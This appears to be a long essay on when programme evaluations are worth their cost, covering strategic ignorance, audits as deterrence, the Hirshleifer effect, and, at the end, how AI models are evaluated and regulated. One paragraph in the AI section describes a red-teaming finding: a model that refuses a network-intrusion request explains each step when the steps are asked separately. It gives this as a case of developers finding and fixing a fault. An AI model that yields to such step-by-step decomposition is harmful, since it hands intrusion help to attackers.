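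The most obvious reason some evaluations don't change decisions is that they come too late. Many of the evaluations in Larson and colleagues' sample took place after the programme had ended. A report that misses the decision on this year's training contract can still inform the next one, but the council has lost a year in which it could have acted.

Snapper and Seaver argue that late findings can also mislead. Programmes often cost as much in their first year as in later ones, but take time to become effective. In their hypothetical example, annual benefits do not cover annual costs until the third year, and total benefits do not overtake total costs until the fourth. Data collected in the second year will show a loss, so a report published a year later will make a programme that is about to pay for itself look like a failure. Snapper and Seaver conclude that it may be better to decide without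 an evaluation than to rely on old data about a new programme.

This goes too far as a general rule. A reader who knows that the figures are a year old and that the programme has been improving can allow for both. The harm comes from treating old figures as current. Also, the people who predict how much a programme will improve are usually the people who run it. If funders always accept the promise of better results next year, no early evaluation can count against a programme.

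Evaluations also fail to change decisions that people have already made. The officials who told Patton that they had acted before the findings arrived may have been right to do so, if they had good information from other sources. In that case the mistake was paying for a study they were not going to wait for. Sometimes the person who wanted the answer has left, and their successor has different questions. Shea's finding about named decision-makers suggests that it helps to agree at the beginning who will act on the results, although this does little good if that person leaves.

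In other cases the person reading an evaluation has no power to act on it. The manager of a Brooklyn crime project could choose which streets to cover, but could not save the agency that funded the project. When Congress closed the agency, local groups still had choices. A project in Atlanta, for example, had raised the share of victim and witness cases that involved direct personal contact from 5% to 97%. Its staff expected the figure to stay at 97% if the county paid for a staff position, and to fall to 5% if it did not. An evaluation of that service would have been more useful to the county than to Congress.

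### When ignorance pays

The explanations so far assume that somebody wanted to know the answer. In *It Pays to be Ignorant*, the economist Lant Pritchett (2002) suggests why the people closest to a programme may not. In his model, advocates who promote a particular programme in government invest too little in learning about its effects, because a credible estimate could weaken their ability to win political support and money.

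A blog post, *This is the fourth summary and commentary on the essays in Reinventing Foreign Aid* (2009), describes the model. Advocates want as much funding as possible, so they must persuade groups that demand different levels of effectiveness. Core supporters are easily satisfied, either because they are altruistic or because they have a stake in the programme, such as a contract to deliver it. A middle group needs more convincing.

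Advocates might avoid a study because it could reduce their funding. Suppose core supporters will secure $4 million for a programme whatever happens, and the middle group will add $6 million if it thinks the programme is more likely to work than not. If the middle group starts out 60% confident, the advocates get $10 million without a study. A conclusive study would leave them with $10 million if the programme works and $4 million if it does not, or $7.6 million on average. They should be willing to give up to $2.4 million to prevent the study.

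If the middle group is only 40% confident, the advocates get $4 million without a study. With one, they have a 40% chance of getting $10 million and a 60% chance of getting $4 million, which averages $6.4 million. Advocates should therefore welcome evaluation when they need to win over sceptics, and resist it when they already have the money.

This does not contradict Good's theorem about free information, which applies to the person making the choice, here the middle group. The advocates are trying to influence that choice, and the same information can have negative value for them.

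The middle group could treat a refusal as evidence against the programme, since advocates who knew that it worked would have nothing to fear from a study. Refusing is safer when the advocates do not know whether the programme works, or when they have a respectable excuse, such as the cost of a trial or the unfairness of a lottery. Both are common, which makes it hard to tell strategic ignorance from ordinary ignorance.

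The scarcity of rigorous evaluations is consistent with Pritchett's model, but evaluations would also be scarce if funders had no interest in evidence. The Brazilian mayors' willingness to pay for evidence counts against a general lack of interest, at least among politicians considering someone else's programme. Ruth Levine writes in Boston Review that aid agencies reward staff for getting projects running and spending money, so evaluation budgets often end up paying for implementation. Managers with these incentives could neglect evaluation even if they didn't fear the results.

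Funders could insist on evaluation if advocates avoid it, but Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2019) warn in *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation* that this could backfire. In their model, organisations first choose how much effort to put into designing a project, and more effort makes the project more likely to be valuable. An evaluation may then expose projects that are not valuable, and the funder supports the most promising ones. The organisations prefer weaker evaluations than the funder would like, even when evaluation is free.

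Surprisingly, more thorough evaluation tends to reduce the effort organisations put into designing their projects. Without an evaluation, the funder can judge projects only by their design, so a slightly inferior design may lose all its funding. With a thorough evaluation, a project with a mediocre design may still turn out well and win funding, and one with an excellent design may fail. Organisations then have less reason to perfect their designs, and the funder can end up with fewer valuable projects.

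This depends heavily on the assumption that everyone can see how good a design is before the evaluation. A funder who can see that has less need of evaluators. Where it is easy to make weak projects look good, removing the evaluation would encourage better presentation, but not necessarily better design. Boleslavsky and colleagues use a mathematical model rather than a test of real funders, so their work identifies a possible drawback of evaluation but doesn't show how large it is.

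### If most trials find little effect

Even a government that acted on every finding would waste money on trials if it could predict their results. The economist and law professor Megan Stevenson raises this possibility for criminal justice in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023). Stevenson argues that most reforms and interventions in this field show little lasting effect when researchers test them rigorously, and that apparent successes often do not hold up in other settings. Stevenson's explanation is that the forces shaping people's lives tend to push them back towards the path they were on, so a small intervention rarely leads to a chain of improvements.

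The argument has limits, some of which Stevenson accepts. Researchers can randomise a few months of counselling much more easily than a change to a whole legal system, so the trials provide little evidence about larger reforms. A temporary effect can also be worth paying for. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, Heller, Shah and colleagues (2017) tested programmes in Chicago that taught young men to slow down and examine their automatic reactions. Arrests for violent crime fell by 45% to 50% during the programme. Even if the effect did not last, this was a large benefit to the people who would otherwise have been attacked.

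Natural experiments, in which something other than a researcher assigns people almost at random, have sometimes found lasting effects. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2023) compared people in a Massachusetts county who were accused of minor offences and happened to get more or less lenient prosecutors. Among borderline defendants, not being prosecuted reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53%. Such studies usually give researchers more choices about the analysis than trials do, which leaves more room for exaggerated results. But they can examine decisions that no court would let a researcher randomise.

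The strength of the evidence from disappointing trials also depends on how likely those trials were to detect a real effect. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of working, and a trial has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. If the trial would detect a real effect 80% of the time, a finding of no effect lowers the probability that the programme works to 17%. If the trial is so small that it would detect a real effect only 20% of the time, the same finding lowers the probability only to 46%. A long list of failed trials is therefore strong evidence for Stevenson's view only if most of them were large enough to detect a worthwhile effect.

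Even if Stevenson is right that new programmes usually fail, further trials can still be worth running. In the earlier example, an agency is considering a $1 million programme that may bring $3 million in benefits, and its trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. If only one programme in ten works, the agency should not launch without evidence, and the trial is worth $115,000. If one in twenty works, the trial is worth $32,500. At about 3%, it is worth nothing, because a favourable result would be too likely to be a false alarm to justify launching.

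False alarms matter well before that point. When one programme in ten works, 36% of favourable results are wrong, and when one in twenty works, more than half are. In such a field, one should expect some successes to disappear on a second attempt, so it is worth repeating a promising trial before many places copy the programme.

The result would be worth $115,000 to a single agency, too little to justify a $500,000 trial. Twenty agencies facing the same choice could justify it together, because the result would be worth $2.3 million to them in total, provided that the programme works equally well in all of them. But if only a quarter of the agencies would base their launch decision on the result, its value would fall to $575,000, barely more than the trial's cost.

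## Is an evaluation worthless if no decision depends on it?

When twenty agencies shared a trial, its calculated value fell as fewer of them were ready to act on the result, and it would be zero if none were. Larson and Berliner accept as a general rule that an evaluation has no value if nobody would act on it. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) applies the same rule to all information, which has value "only if it can affect action".

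The best argument for this strict view is that the money has other uses. The city's training scheme costs $2,000 per trainee, so the $60,000 set aside for evaluation would pay for 30 more places. If the scheme works, those 30 people would earn $120,000 more in total. An evaluation that doesn't change what anyone does would deprive 30 people of training without benefiting anyone else.

Under the strict view, a study is worthless only if no possible finding could have changed anyone's actions, so a study that confirms the council's plan may still have value.

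### Findings that change how people think

Researchers distinguish three ways of using evaluation findings. In instrumental use, someone applies a finding to a specific decision, such as whether to renew a contract. In conceptual use, a finding changes how people understand a problem without leading directly to a decision. In symbolic use, people cite an evaluation to justify or display a decision they have already made.

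The first objection to the strict view is that it ignores conceptual use, which seems to be at least as common as instrumental use. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, Weiss said that a study rarely changes the direction of the programme it examined, but that ideas from evaluations often shape later policy. Researchers call this "enlightenment". The ideas reach policymakers through their staff, expert commissions, newspapers, interest groups and networks of specialists. Legislators are often more receptive to evidence from interest groups than from academics, because they understand what an interest group wants and expect its opponents to point out its errors.

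Weiss also doubts that most decisions have a clear moment of choice. Officials in different offices take small steps, each of which closes off some options, and people recognise the result as a decision only later. Because these officials do not think of themselves as deciding, they do not look for evidence. They act on what they already know, so a finding can influence them only if it has become common knowledge.

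Even when there is a clear choice to make, many people usually have a say in it. Weiss quotes the evaluation theorist Lee Cronbach, who wanted evaluators to provide "information that supports negotiation" instead of trying to identify the correct decision. For example, an evaluation might suggest that work requirements both move people off welfare and give them the independence they want. Liberals and conservatives could then support the same policy for different reasons.

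The strict view is consistent with most of this. If two parties agree on a welfare policy because of an evaluation, the government spends its money differently, even if nobody can say exactly when the evaluation had its effect. Weiss's argument is a reason not to look for a single decision-maker and a single date, but it doesn't show that information has value when nobody ever acts on it.

A finding can also contribute to a decision that it could not change alone. The councillor in the earlier example is 90% sure that the training scheme works. One report of no effect lowers that probability to 69%, so the councillor still votes to renew. A second, independent report of no effect lowers it to 36%, and the councillor votes to close. One report alone is worth nothing to the councillor, but the prospect of two is worth $28,000. If the council buys the second study only when the first finds no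 effect, it will spend about $26,500 on average, slightly less than the information is worth.

Conceptual use makes it easy to defend a poor study, because anyone who has paid for an ignored report can say that it will eventually influence people's thinking. That influence may also be harmful. The badly designed evaluations of Scared Straight could change how people thought about delinquency just as a good trial could, and once an idea becomes common knowledge, people repeat it without the margin of error.

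### Behaving well because evaluators are coming

An evaluation can change behaviour before it finds anything. Suppose the training provider could save $50,000 a year by cutting classes short, and the contract sets a fine of $200,000 if auditors catch it. If the council sends auditors in one year out of three, chosen at random, and they always notice short classes, a provider that cheats would pay an average of about $67,000 a year in fines. That is more than it would save, so it does better to teach the full 200 hours.

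Every audit then finds that the provider has kept to the contract, and the council renews as planned. No report ever changes the council's decision, but the trainees get their classes because the audits take place. At $60,000 each, the audits cost $20,000 a year on average. The usual calculation of the value of information omits this benefit because it assumes that gathering evidence does not change what is being studied.

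This is an exception to Larson and Berliner's claim that only better-informed decisions can justify an evaluation. The provider makes its decision in response to the prospect of an audit, not to anything the auditors report. Larson and Berliner treat the staff's response to evaluators as part of the evaluation process, not an outcome.

Deterrence still depends on a decision that somebody would make. The provider teaches full classes because a bad report would lead to a fine. If the council never read the reports, the audits would deter the provider only until it learned this. The council may also be tempted to cancel an audit at the last minute, since by then the provider has already taught the classes and cancelling saves $60,000. A provider that expects the council to cancel will cheat. The council can prevent this by giving an independent auditor the money and the power to choose the year.

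People who evaluate aid programmes disagree about how much to use evaluation as a threat. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluations with impact*, want funders to tie money for expansion to rigorous evidence of results, after perhaps five to seven years in which organisations can experiment and fail without losing their grants. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Heidi McAnnally-Linz and Annie Duflo of the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action advise donors to treat evaluation as research and development, not as a way to hold organisations accountable. They warn that rewarding organisations for evaluating too much leads to poor studies, which waste money and confuse debates about what works.

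### Evaluation as reassurance

Managers sometimes spend a lot of time and effort gathering information and then ignore it. Martha Feldman and James March, as summarised by the blog Eight to Late (2012), argue that gathering information is a symbol of competence, and that people judge a manager's competence by how much information the manager collects. Weiss cites the same work and notes that officials who commission studies and consult experts show their colleagues and the public that they are doing what good decision-makers do.

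An evaluation can serve other purposes whatever it finds. Councillors quarrelling over the training scheme may agree to stop until the report arrives. Residents may trust the council more if they believe somebody is checking how it spends their taxes. On a cynical view, evaluation is mainly a public ritual that makes government look rational.

The evaluation of Mexico's Progresa programme is a well-known case of possible symbolic use. From 1997 the government gave cash to poor families whose children attended school and had medical check-ups. Researchers estimated that the programme would add 0.7 years to the average participating child's schooling, and that it reduced the risk of illness in the first six months of life by 25%. New governments in Mexico had usually scrapped their predecessors' social programmes, but Progresa survived when the ruling party lost power.

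Shah and colleagues report that some observers think the government had already chosen the programme and wanted the evaluation as political cover. They quote Lant Pritchett, who argues that everyone involved in the design knew the programme was not a cost-effective way to increase schooling. In Pritchett's view, the designers cared about the transfers themselves, and the rigorous experiment helped protect those transfers from political interference.

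If that is right, the evaluation did not inform the government that commissioned it, but it may still have changed how Mexico spent a large amount of money. That would be a benefit only if Progresa deserved protection. A government could use the same tactic to protect a bad programme, especially if it could suppress an unfavourable report.

An evaluation also reassures people only if they believe it could have reached the opposite conclusion. If Mexicans had thought the researchers would praise any programme, that praise would not have protected any of them. Symbolic use therefore works only while some evaluations lead governments to change course. A council that just wants a six-month truce can vote to postpone the argument, which costs much less than a study.

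### Knowledge for its own sake

Some people think knowledge is worth having even if nobody uses it, and the strict view contains no argument that would change their minds. But a council that wanted to spend its $60,000 on knowledge for its own sake would need to explain why it chose to study the earnings of a few hundred trainees rather than fund, say, an archaeological dig. A more practical argument is that taxpayers are entitled to know what their money bought. That is a good reason to publish accounts and results, but it doesn't help a council decide how many trainees to trace.

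A stronger reason to seek knowledge is that it may inform decisions nobody can yet name. Santhosh Mathew, a senior official in India's rural development ministry, told Shah and colleagues that a study in the state of Bihar might prove useful in Rwanda. Such decisions can count under the strict view if somebody estimates how often they happen and how much they are worth.

J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials of programmes against poverty. Shah and colleagues counted 626 J-PAL evaluations, and the network's website listed seven kinds of programme that had expanded after a trial showed that they worked, about one for every 90 evaluations. Australia's aid agency estimated in 2011 that evaluations funded by 3ie, another organisation in this field, cost $250,000 on average. At that price, a rough estimate is that J-PAL's evaluations would have cost about $22 million for each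 kind of programme that expanded.

A programme that reaches enough people could easily repay the $22 million. A trial in Kenya found that treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms improved attendance. An organisation then formed to promote the treatment, and programmes it supported reached 37 million children in Kenya and India in the 2013–14 school year. A net benefit of 60 cents per child that year would cover the full amount, although researchers still dispute how much deworming helps. The count of seven also leaves out programmes that funders dropped after poor results.

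Unforeseen uses can therefore justify a budget for research even though nobody knows which studies will be useful. They are a much weaker justification for a particular local study. Few people outside the city will ever hear of a survey of its training provider's attendance records, so it is very unlikely to help someone in Rwanda.

### When information does harm

A single rational chooser cannot expect to lose by looking at free information, but a group of people can. In Hirshleifer's model, everyone owns claims to next year's corn. Some claims pay out in a good year and others in a bad one. A trader who secretly learns which kind of year is coming can sell the claims that will be worthless and buy more of the others. In the paper's numerical example, being able to do this raises the trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns at once, prices change but everyone ends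 up with the same corn as before, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

The secret information changes the trader's decisions and makes the trader richer, but only at other people's expense. Information can therefore affect decisions without benefiting society, so counting the decisions an evaluation changed can overstate its value. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that they have the fastest horse and expect to win $90 by betting on it, they will share the cost of the race, even though they cannot all win.

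Public information does harm when it prevents people from sharing risk. Suppose wet and dry summers are equally likely. One farmer will harvest 100 sacks of corn in a wet summer and none in a dry one, and the reverse is true for a neighbour. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each is sure of 50 sacks. But if an accurate forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who will harvest 100 sacks has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing.

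If a farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks, 50 certain sacks give a utility of about 7.1, while the gamble gives 5 on average. Since 25 certain sacks also give a utility of 5, each farmer should be willing to give up as many as 25 sacks to stop the forecast. Hirshleifer shows more generally that cautious people in this position would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

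Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, finds that better information can make everyone worse off. This happens in competitive markets for risk if people's combined demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all the wealth. But people can also use public information to prepare for a shock on their own. *The Two Faces of Information* gives the conditions under which this benefit is smaller than the loss from reduced risk-sharing, making even free, precise public information undesirable.

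The harm disappears if the farmers make their agreement before the forecast. A forecast can also help if it comes early enough for them to plant a crop that suits the weather. Hirshleifer finds that public information has social value when people can change what they produce. Similarly, charities that want to insure each other against the failure of their projects should sign an agreement before evaluators publish the results, because afterwards the successful charities will have no reason to join.

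Publicly commissioning a study can also change the situation it is meant to assess. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* analyses how acquiring information publicly can alter the decision-maker's own prior, possibly enough to make the information's value negative. For example, if the council announced a study of whether to close the training scheme, the best trainers might leave for safer jobs. If their departure cut the scheme's chance of working from 60% to 40%, the council could expect to gain $200,000 by following the report. It could have expected the same gain by renewing the scheme without a study, so the $21,000 it spent on the earnings comparison would have been wasted.

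### Does the strict view rule anything out?

Defenders of the strict view usually count more kinds of decisions, as Larson and Berliner do when they list five. Their list includes even slow changes in research methods. They credit both the *Literary Digest* poll and the 1950s trials of the Salk polio vaccine with making researchers take selection bias more seriously.

With a list this long, almost any evaluation passes, because a published report might always give some researcher an idea for another study, and it would be hard to prove that it had not. If no evaluation can fail, the strict view does not help a council turn one down.

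Sponsors can test whether a decision depends on an evaluation before they pay for it. They should write down a possible finding, who would act differently because of it, what that person would do otherwise, and when they will decide. For example, a sponsor might write that the council will not sign next year's contract if the study finds that trainees gain less than $1,780 each, or that the head trainer will drop a module in January if a third of the class has stopped attending. A survey of trainees' satisfaction fails the test if nobody can name a score that would change what they do.

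The Center for Global Development's *Design Evaluations That Start from the Policy Questions and Decision Space* recommends something similar, called an evidence uptake plan. Researchers and policymakers list the possible results in advance and match each one to a response. The plan is not binding, but preparing it helps secure policymakers' commitment. When an HIV awareness campaign in Botswana produced mixed results, officials and their partners readily agreed not to expand it because they had already discussed what to do in that case. McAnnally-Linz and Duflo advise organisations to evaluate only if they are willing to change what they do.

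This test needs to be applied with care because, as Weiss points out, officials often cannot say what information they need, and school staff tend to ask for test scores whatever they have to decide. It is probably better to ask them what they would do if the study found a particular result. Some will still promise to act and then not do so, or name a reader who doesn't intend to read the report. A written record of their answers at least lets others check them later, and gives them a reason to distrust a sponsor who repeatedly breaks such promises.

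Two kinds of evaluation need a slightly different version of the test. For an audit meant to deter cheating, the sponsor should name who would cheat without it and what the penalty would be. For general research, the sponsor need only describe a type of reader, such as officials deciding whether to start a training scheme, and estimate how many there are. Evaluations whose uses nobody can foresee will always fail the test, so a research funder could reserve part of its budget for them and judge that part by its record.

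The test still rules out a study whose results arrive after the last relevant contract has been signed, one that a manager wants only as a sign of competence, and one whose sponsor will continue the programme whatever the results. If its critics are right, the Progresa evaluation would have failed the test as a guide for the Mexican government. It could have passed as a guide for other governments considering similar programmes, and those governments would have had reason to pay for part of it.

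### One government's choice or general knowledge

In the 2010s, economists and evaluators working on poverty argued about which readers an evaluation should serve. Shah and colleagues, who all worked at IDinsight, divide impact evaluations into two types. Knowledge-focused evaluations are primarily meant to build general knowledge about development. Decision-focused evaluations are meant to inform one organisation's decision about a programme for a particular population, place and period. The organisation chooses the question, and the evaluators work closely with its managers and fit the study to its deadline and budget. A decision-focused evaluation should go ahead only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Shah and colleagues accept that any real study will have some features of both.

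One criticism of academic evaluations is that researchers choose questions that journals will publish, which are often not the ones that managers need to answer. Academic work is also slow. In a random sample of 113 impact evaluations, publication came on average more than four years after the last data collection, compared with about one year for evaluations that governments commissioned.

Strong results may also go unused. A trial in India found that regular immunisation camps raised the share of fully immunised children from 6% to 18%, and that adding small gifts for families raised it to 39%. The gifts also halved the cost per immunised child, to $28. Eight years later, Shah and colleagues knew of no significant expansion. The charity that had run the camps immunised only 1,324 children in 2014.

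By contrast, a study in Zambia informed a decision by the National Malaria Control Centre, which was about to distribute six to seven million bed nets. The centre's guidelines required health workers to deliver the nets door to door and hang them up. IDinsight tested a cheaper method, handing out nets at places such as schools and churches, and found that 96% of registered households came to collect them. The results arrived within four months, in time for the centre to relax its guidelines. The study cost $150,000 and saved the government up to $2 million. If changing the guidelines would save the full $2 million, the study was worth paying for as long as it had more than a 7.5% chance of changing them.

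An organization that commissions a study may still be unable to act fully on its findings. In Cambodia, IDinsight found that 50% of targeted households would buy a $50 latrine if they could borrow the money, compared with 12% if they had to pay at once. The charity that commissioned the study then hoped to sell at least 36,000 latrines a year on credit, but its lending partners could make only 10,000 loans.

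These cases show that quick, tailored evaluations can change decisions, but not how often, because Shah and colleagues chose the cases from the work of their own organisation, which sells such evaluations. A fair comparison would follow a random sample of both types of evaluation and count the decisions each changed.

Markus Goldstein, an economist at the World Bank, replied in a blog post that the distinction was "not really helpful". (Shah and colleagues had quoted his remark that researchers who meet a ministry usually wonder what paper they can get out of it.) Goldstein agrees that some experiments designed to isolate a point of economic theory have no immediate use. But most evaluations examine whether people take up a programme, what it achieves and why, and in his experience policymakers want to know all of this. Researchers can also share results with them long before publication.

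Goldstein also defends long questionnaires, because an evaluation that measures only a programme's intended outcome may miss its largest benefit. For example, a health programme may enable people to work more. This is a good argument against making every study as cheap as possible. The penicillin allergy trial supports it, since recording costs and quality of life made that trial far more valuable. But programme managers who ask for a long list of outcomes may not have considered which ones could change their decision.

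McAnnally-Linz and Duflo argue that an evaluation can serve both theory and decisions. They describe a trial in Zambia that compared two ways of recruiting community health workers. Advertisements that stressed career opportunities attracted people who were better qualified and did the job better than those attracted by advertisements that stressed helping the community. The health ministry used the result in recruiting 5,000 workers, and researchers learned what motivates people to do such work. In Ghana, researchers began a study without an organisation that planned to use the results. They found that farmers invested too little mainly because of risk rather than a lack of cash. Ghana's insurance industry then adopted the rainfall insurance they had tested.

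Such examples show that one study can serve both purposes. But one purpose has to take priority when there isn't enough money or time for both, as when a minister needs an answer in four months and testing a theory takes four years of data. McAnnally-Linz and Duflo acknowledge that academic careers and funding cycles favour first tests of new ideas, and that their organisation has done much less work on adapting ideas to new places.

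How much a local decision-maker can learn from general research depends largely on whether results carry over from place to place. Shah and colleagues cite work by Pritchett and Justin Sandefur, who compared estimates of how class size and private schooling affect test scores, and of how schooling affects earnings. They found that applying a rigorous estimate from one place to another produced much larger errors than using a less rigorous estimate from the place where the decision was being made.

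Eva Vivalt's *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* describes a data set that covers more programmes, made up of impact evaluation results that a non-profit organisation collected from academic studies. According to Shah and colleagues, a 2015 version of the analysis found that when several studies measured the same effect of the same type of programme, the standard deviation of their results was 1.9 times the average result. In medicine the ratio is typically between 0.1 and 0.5. Some of the variation in Vivalt's data must come from chance errors in small studies, so the true effects probably vary less than the results.

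Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, also finds that programmes run by governments have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. In a Kenyan trial, test scores improved in schools that received an extra teacher on a short-term contract from the charity World Vision. Scores hardly improved in schools that received one from the government at the same time and in a similar area. The researchers thought this was partly because the teachers' union had campaigned against the government's plan to hire 18,000 such teachers. A government that relied on a charity's pilot could therefore be misled even if the pilot took place in its own country.

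Goldstein thinks these worries underestimate policymakers, who know their own circumstances and adapt lessons instead of copying programmes. Vivalt's 2020 results give this some support, because accounting for the studies' characteristics appreciably reduces the unexplained variation. But the Brazilian mayors in the earlier experiment did not distinguish between evidence from rich and poor countries, so policymakers may need help adapting what they read.

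Research that applies poorly to other places can still be valuable, because every additional reader gets it free. The council described earlier estimates that trainees gain $2,400 each, with a standard deviation of $2,000. If it reads about a very large, flawless trial in another city, where the effect typically differs from the local one by $4,000, the trial is still worth about $96,000 to the council. That is as much as a local study that allocates places by lottery and has 50 people in each group. If the typical difference is $8,000, the trial is worth about $28,000.

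A council with 500 trainees would still do better to run its own lottery study with 250 people in each group, which is worth $170,500 after costs. But a town with 50 trainees has only a tenth as much at stake. A study with 50 people in each group would cost the town $7,500 and be worth $9,600, and it could get the same value from the distant trial for free. A ministry with six million nets to distribute can justify an evaluation designed for its own decision, while a small charity will often do better to rely on research done for everyone, even if that research fits its circumstances poorly.

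## What are evaluations of AI systems for?

A company that builds AI models is in much the same position as the ministry with six million nets. Millions of people may use a single model, so the company can afford tests designed for its own decisions. Most of these tests give the model a set of tasks and score what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers search for any request or trick that makes the model misbehave.

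Developers run most of the tests themselves. Outside evaluators include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. Both groups test for the purposes of compliance, change or science, and often use the same test for more than one of these purposes.

### What the rules require

In late 2026 the main rules and promises about testing the most capable models were as follows.

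| Source of the duty | What developers must test for | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Large-scale harms, usually with independent evaluators | The developer must reduce the risk, and the European Commission can order changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses and publishes | Whatever the developer's published framework promises, with fines for breaking it |
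| Developers' own safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities that the developer lists | Stronger safeguards or a delay, as the developer decides |
| US federal government | Nothing compulsory | No fixed consequence |

The AI Act's strictest testing duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the harms to consider include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model. It also reports that amendments have delayed the separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 or later.

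Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for testing throughout a model's life. It also calls for developers to consider the software around the model and the computing power available to its users, because a model that fails a task alone may succeed with tools and a hundred attempts.

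A developer that has signed the code must submit a report on a model's risks, safeguards and external evaluations before releasing it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must correct it immediately. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they have to justify.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 29 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some about external evaluations. Mondaq's *The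 European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step, after which the Commission can run its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The law does not set a level of risk above which developers must withhold a model. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply fully with the law, much as the training provider could pass its audit without teaching anyone.

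Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". This may be innocent, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has good reason to promise less in the legal version. But if so, the law discourages the ambitious commitments it was supposed to make enforceable.

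The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

### Choosing and repairing models

Companies do most of their internal testing to make decisions that regulators don't see. Developers train many versions of a model and have to choose among them, sometimes every day.

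Suppose version A answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly and version B answers 82%. If each version had its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a researcher could not claim that B is better. But a developer that has to pick one and has no other reason to prefer either should pick B, because there is about a 79% chance that it is better.

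Giving both versions the same 500 questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose their answers differ on only 30 questions, with B right on 20 of those and A right on the other 10. The gap is still two points, but its standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the chance that B is better rises to about 97%.

Scores produced this way are less suitable for publication. If ten versions each have a true score of 80%, and each is tested on its own 500 questions, the highest of the ten scores will be nearly 83% on average. Choosing the version with that score does no harm, because the others are no better, but advertising the 83% exaggerates how good it is.

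Developers who want to fix a fault need the failed answers more than the score. Suppose red-teamers discover that a model refuses to explain how to break into a computer network, but explains each step when asked about it separately. The developer can add examples of this trick to the training data and test the model again. A second test on the same requests would mostly show that the model has learned those requests, so a careful developer leaves some requests out of training and tests on those. Even these become less informative after several rounds, because the developer keeps whichever changes improve the score on them.

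Whether a test affects a model also depends on office politics. Jason Wei, who built a multilingual mathematics benchmark at Google, writes in *Successful language model evals* that people run the tests their managers value. He worked on that benchmark with a colleague from another team, where it then gained some popularity. He adds that popular tests have used very simple grading, such as multiple choice or checking a number. Easy grading suits a developer comparing versions every day, but it favours abilities that produce a short, checkable answer.

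### Indices and trends

Researchers who want to know how fast AI is improving have a problem with benchmarks. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer tell them apart, and the next one is on a different scale. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by merging many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looks for the values that best fit the known scores through the formula:

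expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Raising a(C − D) from 0 to 2 increases the expected score to 88%, and raising it from 2 to 4 increases the score to 98%. The same gain in capability adds 38 points the first time and only 10 the second, so progress on a single benchmark seems to slow as scores approach 100%. The index can also be used to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the two tests.

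METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A 50% success rate is convenient for tracking a trend because the data fix the curve most precisely there, but it is a poor guide for an employer. If a model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, it will succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks. An employer who needs 99% reliability can trust it only with tasks of up to about five minutes.

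These measurements help people plan ahead, including legislators, investors and the developers themselves. They are currently used in the argument about whether the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind. A legislator might conclude that a six-month delay would use up the whole lead.

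But Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, for example by training on their outputs. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, their Chinese rivals would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the balance might hardly change. The estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following, which nobody can observe directly. Still, the legislator needs to know what would happen under the policy, which this estimate addresses and the current gap of six to seven months does not.

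### One score, two purposes

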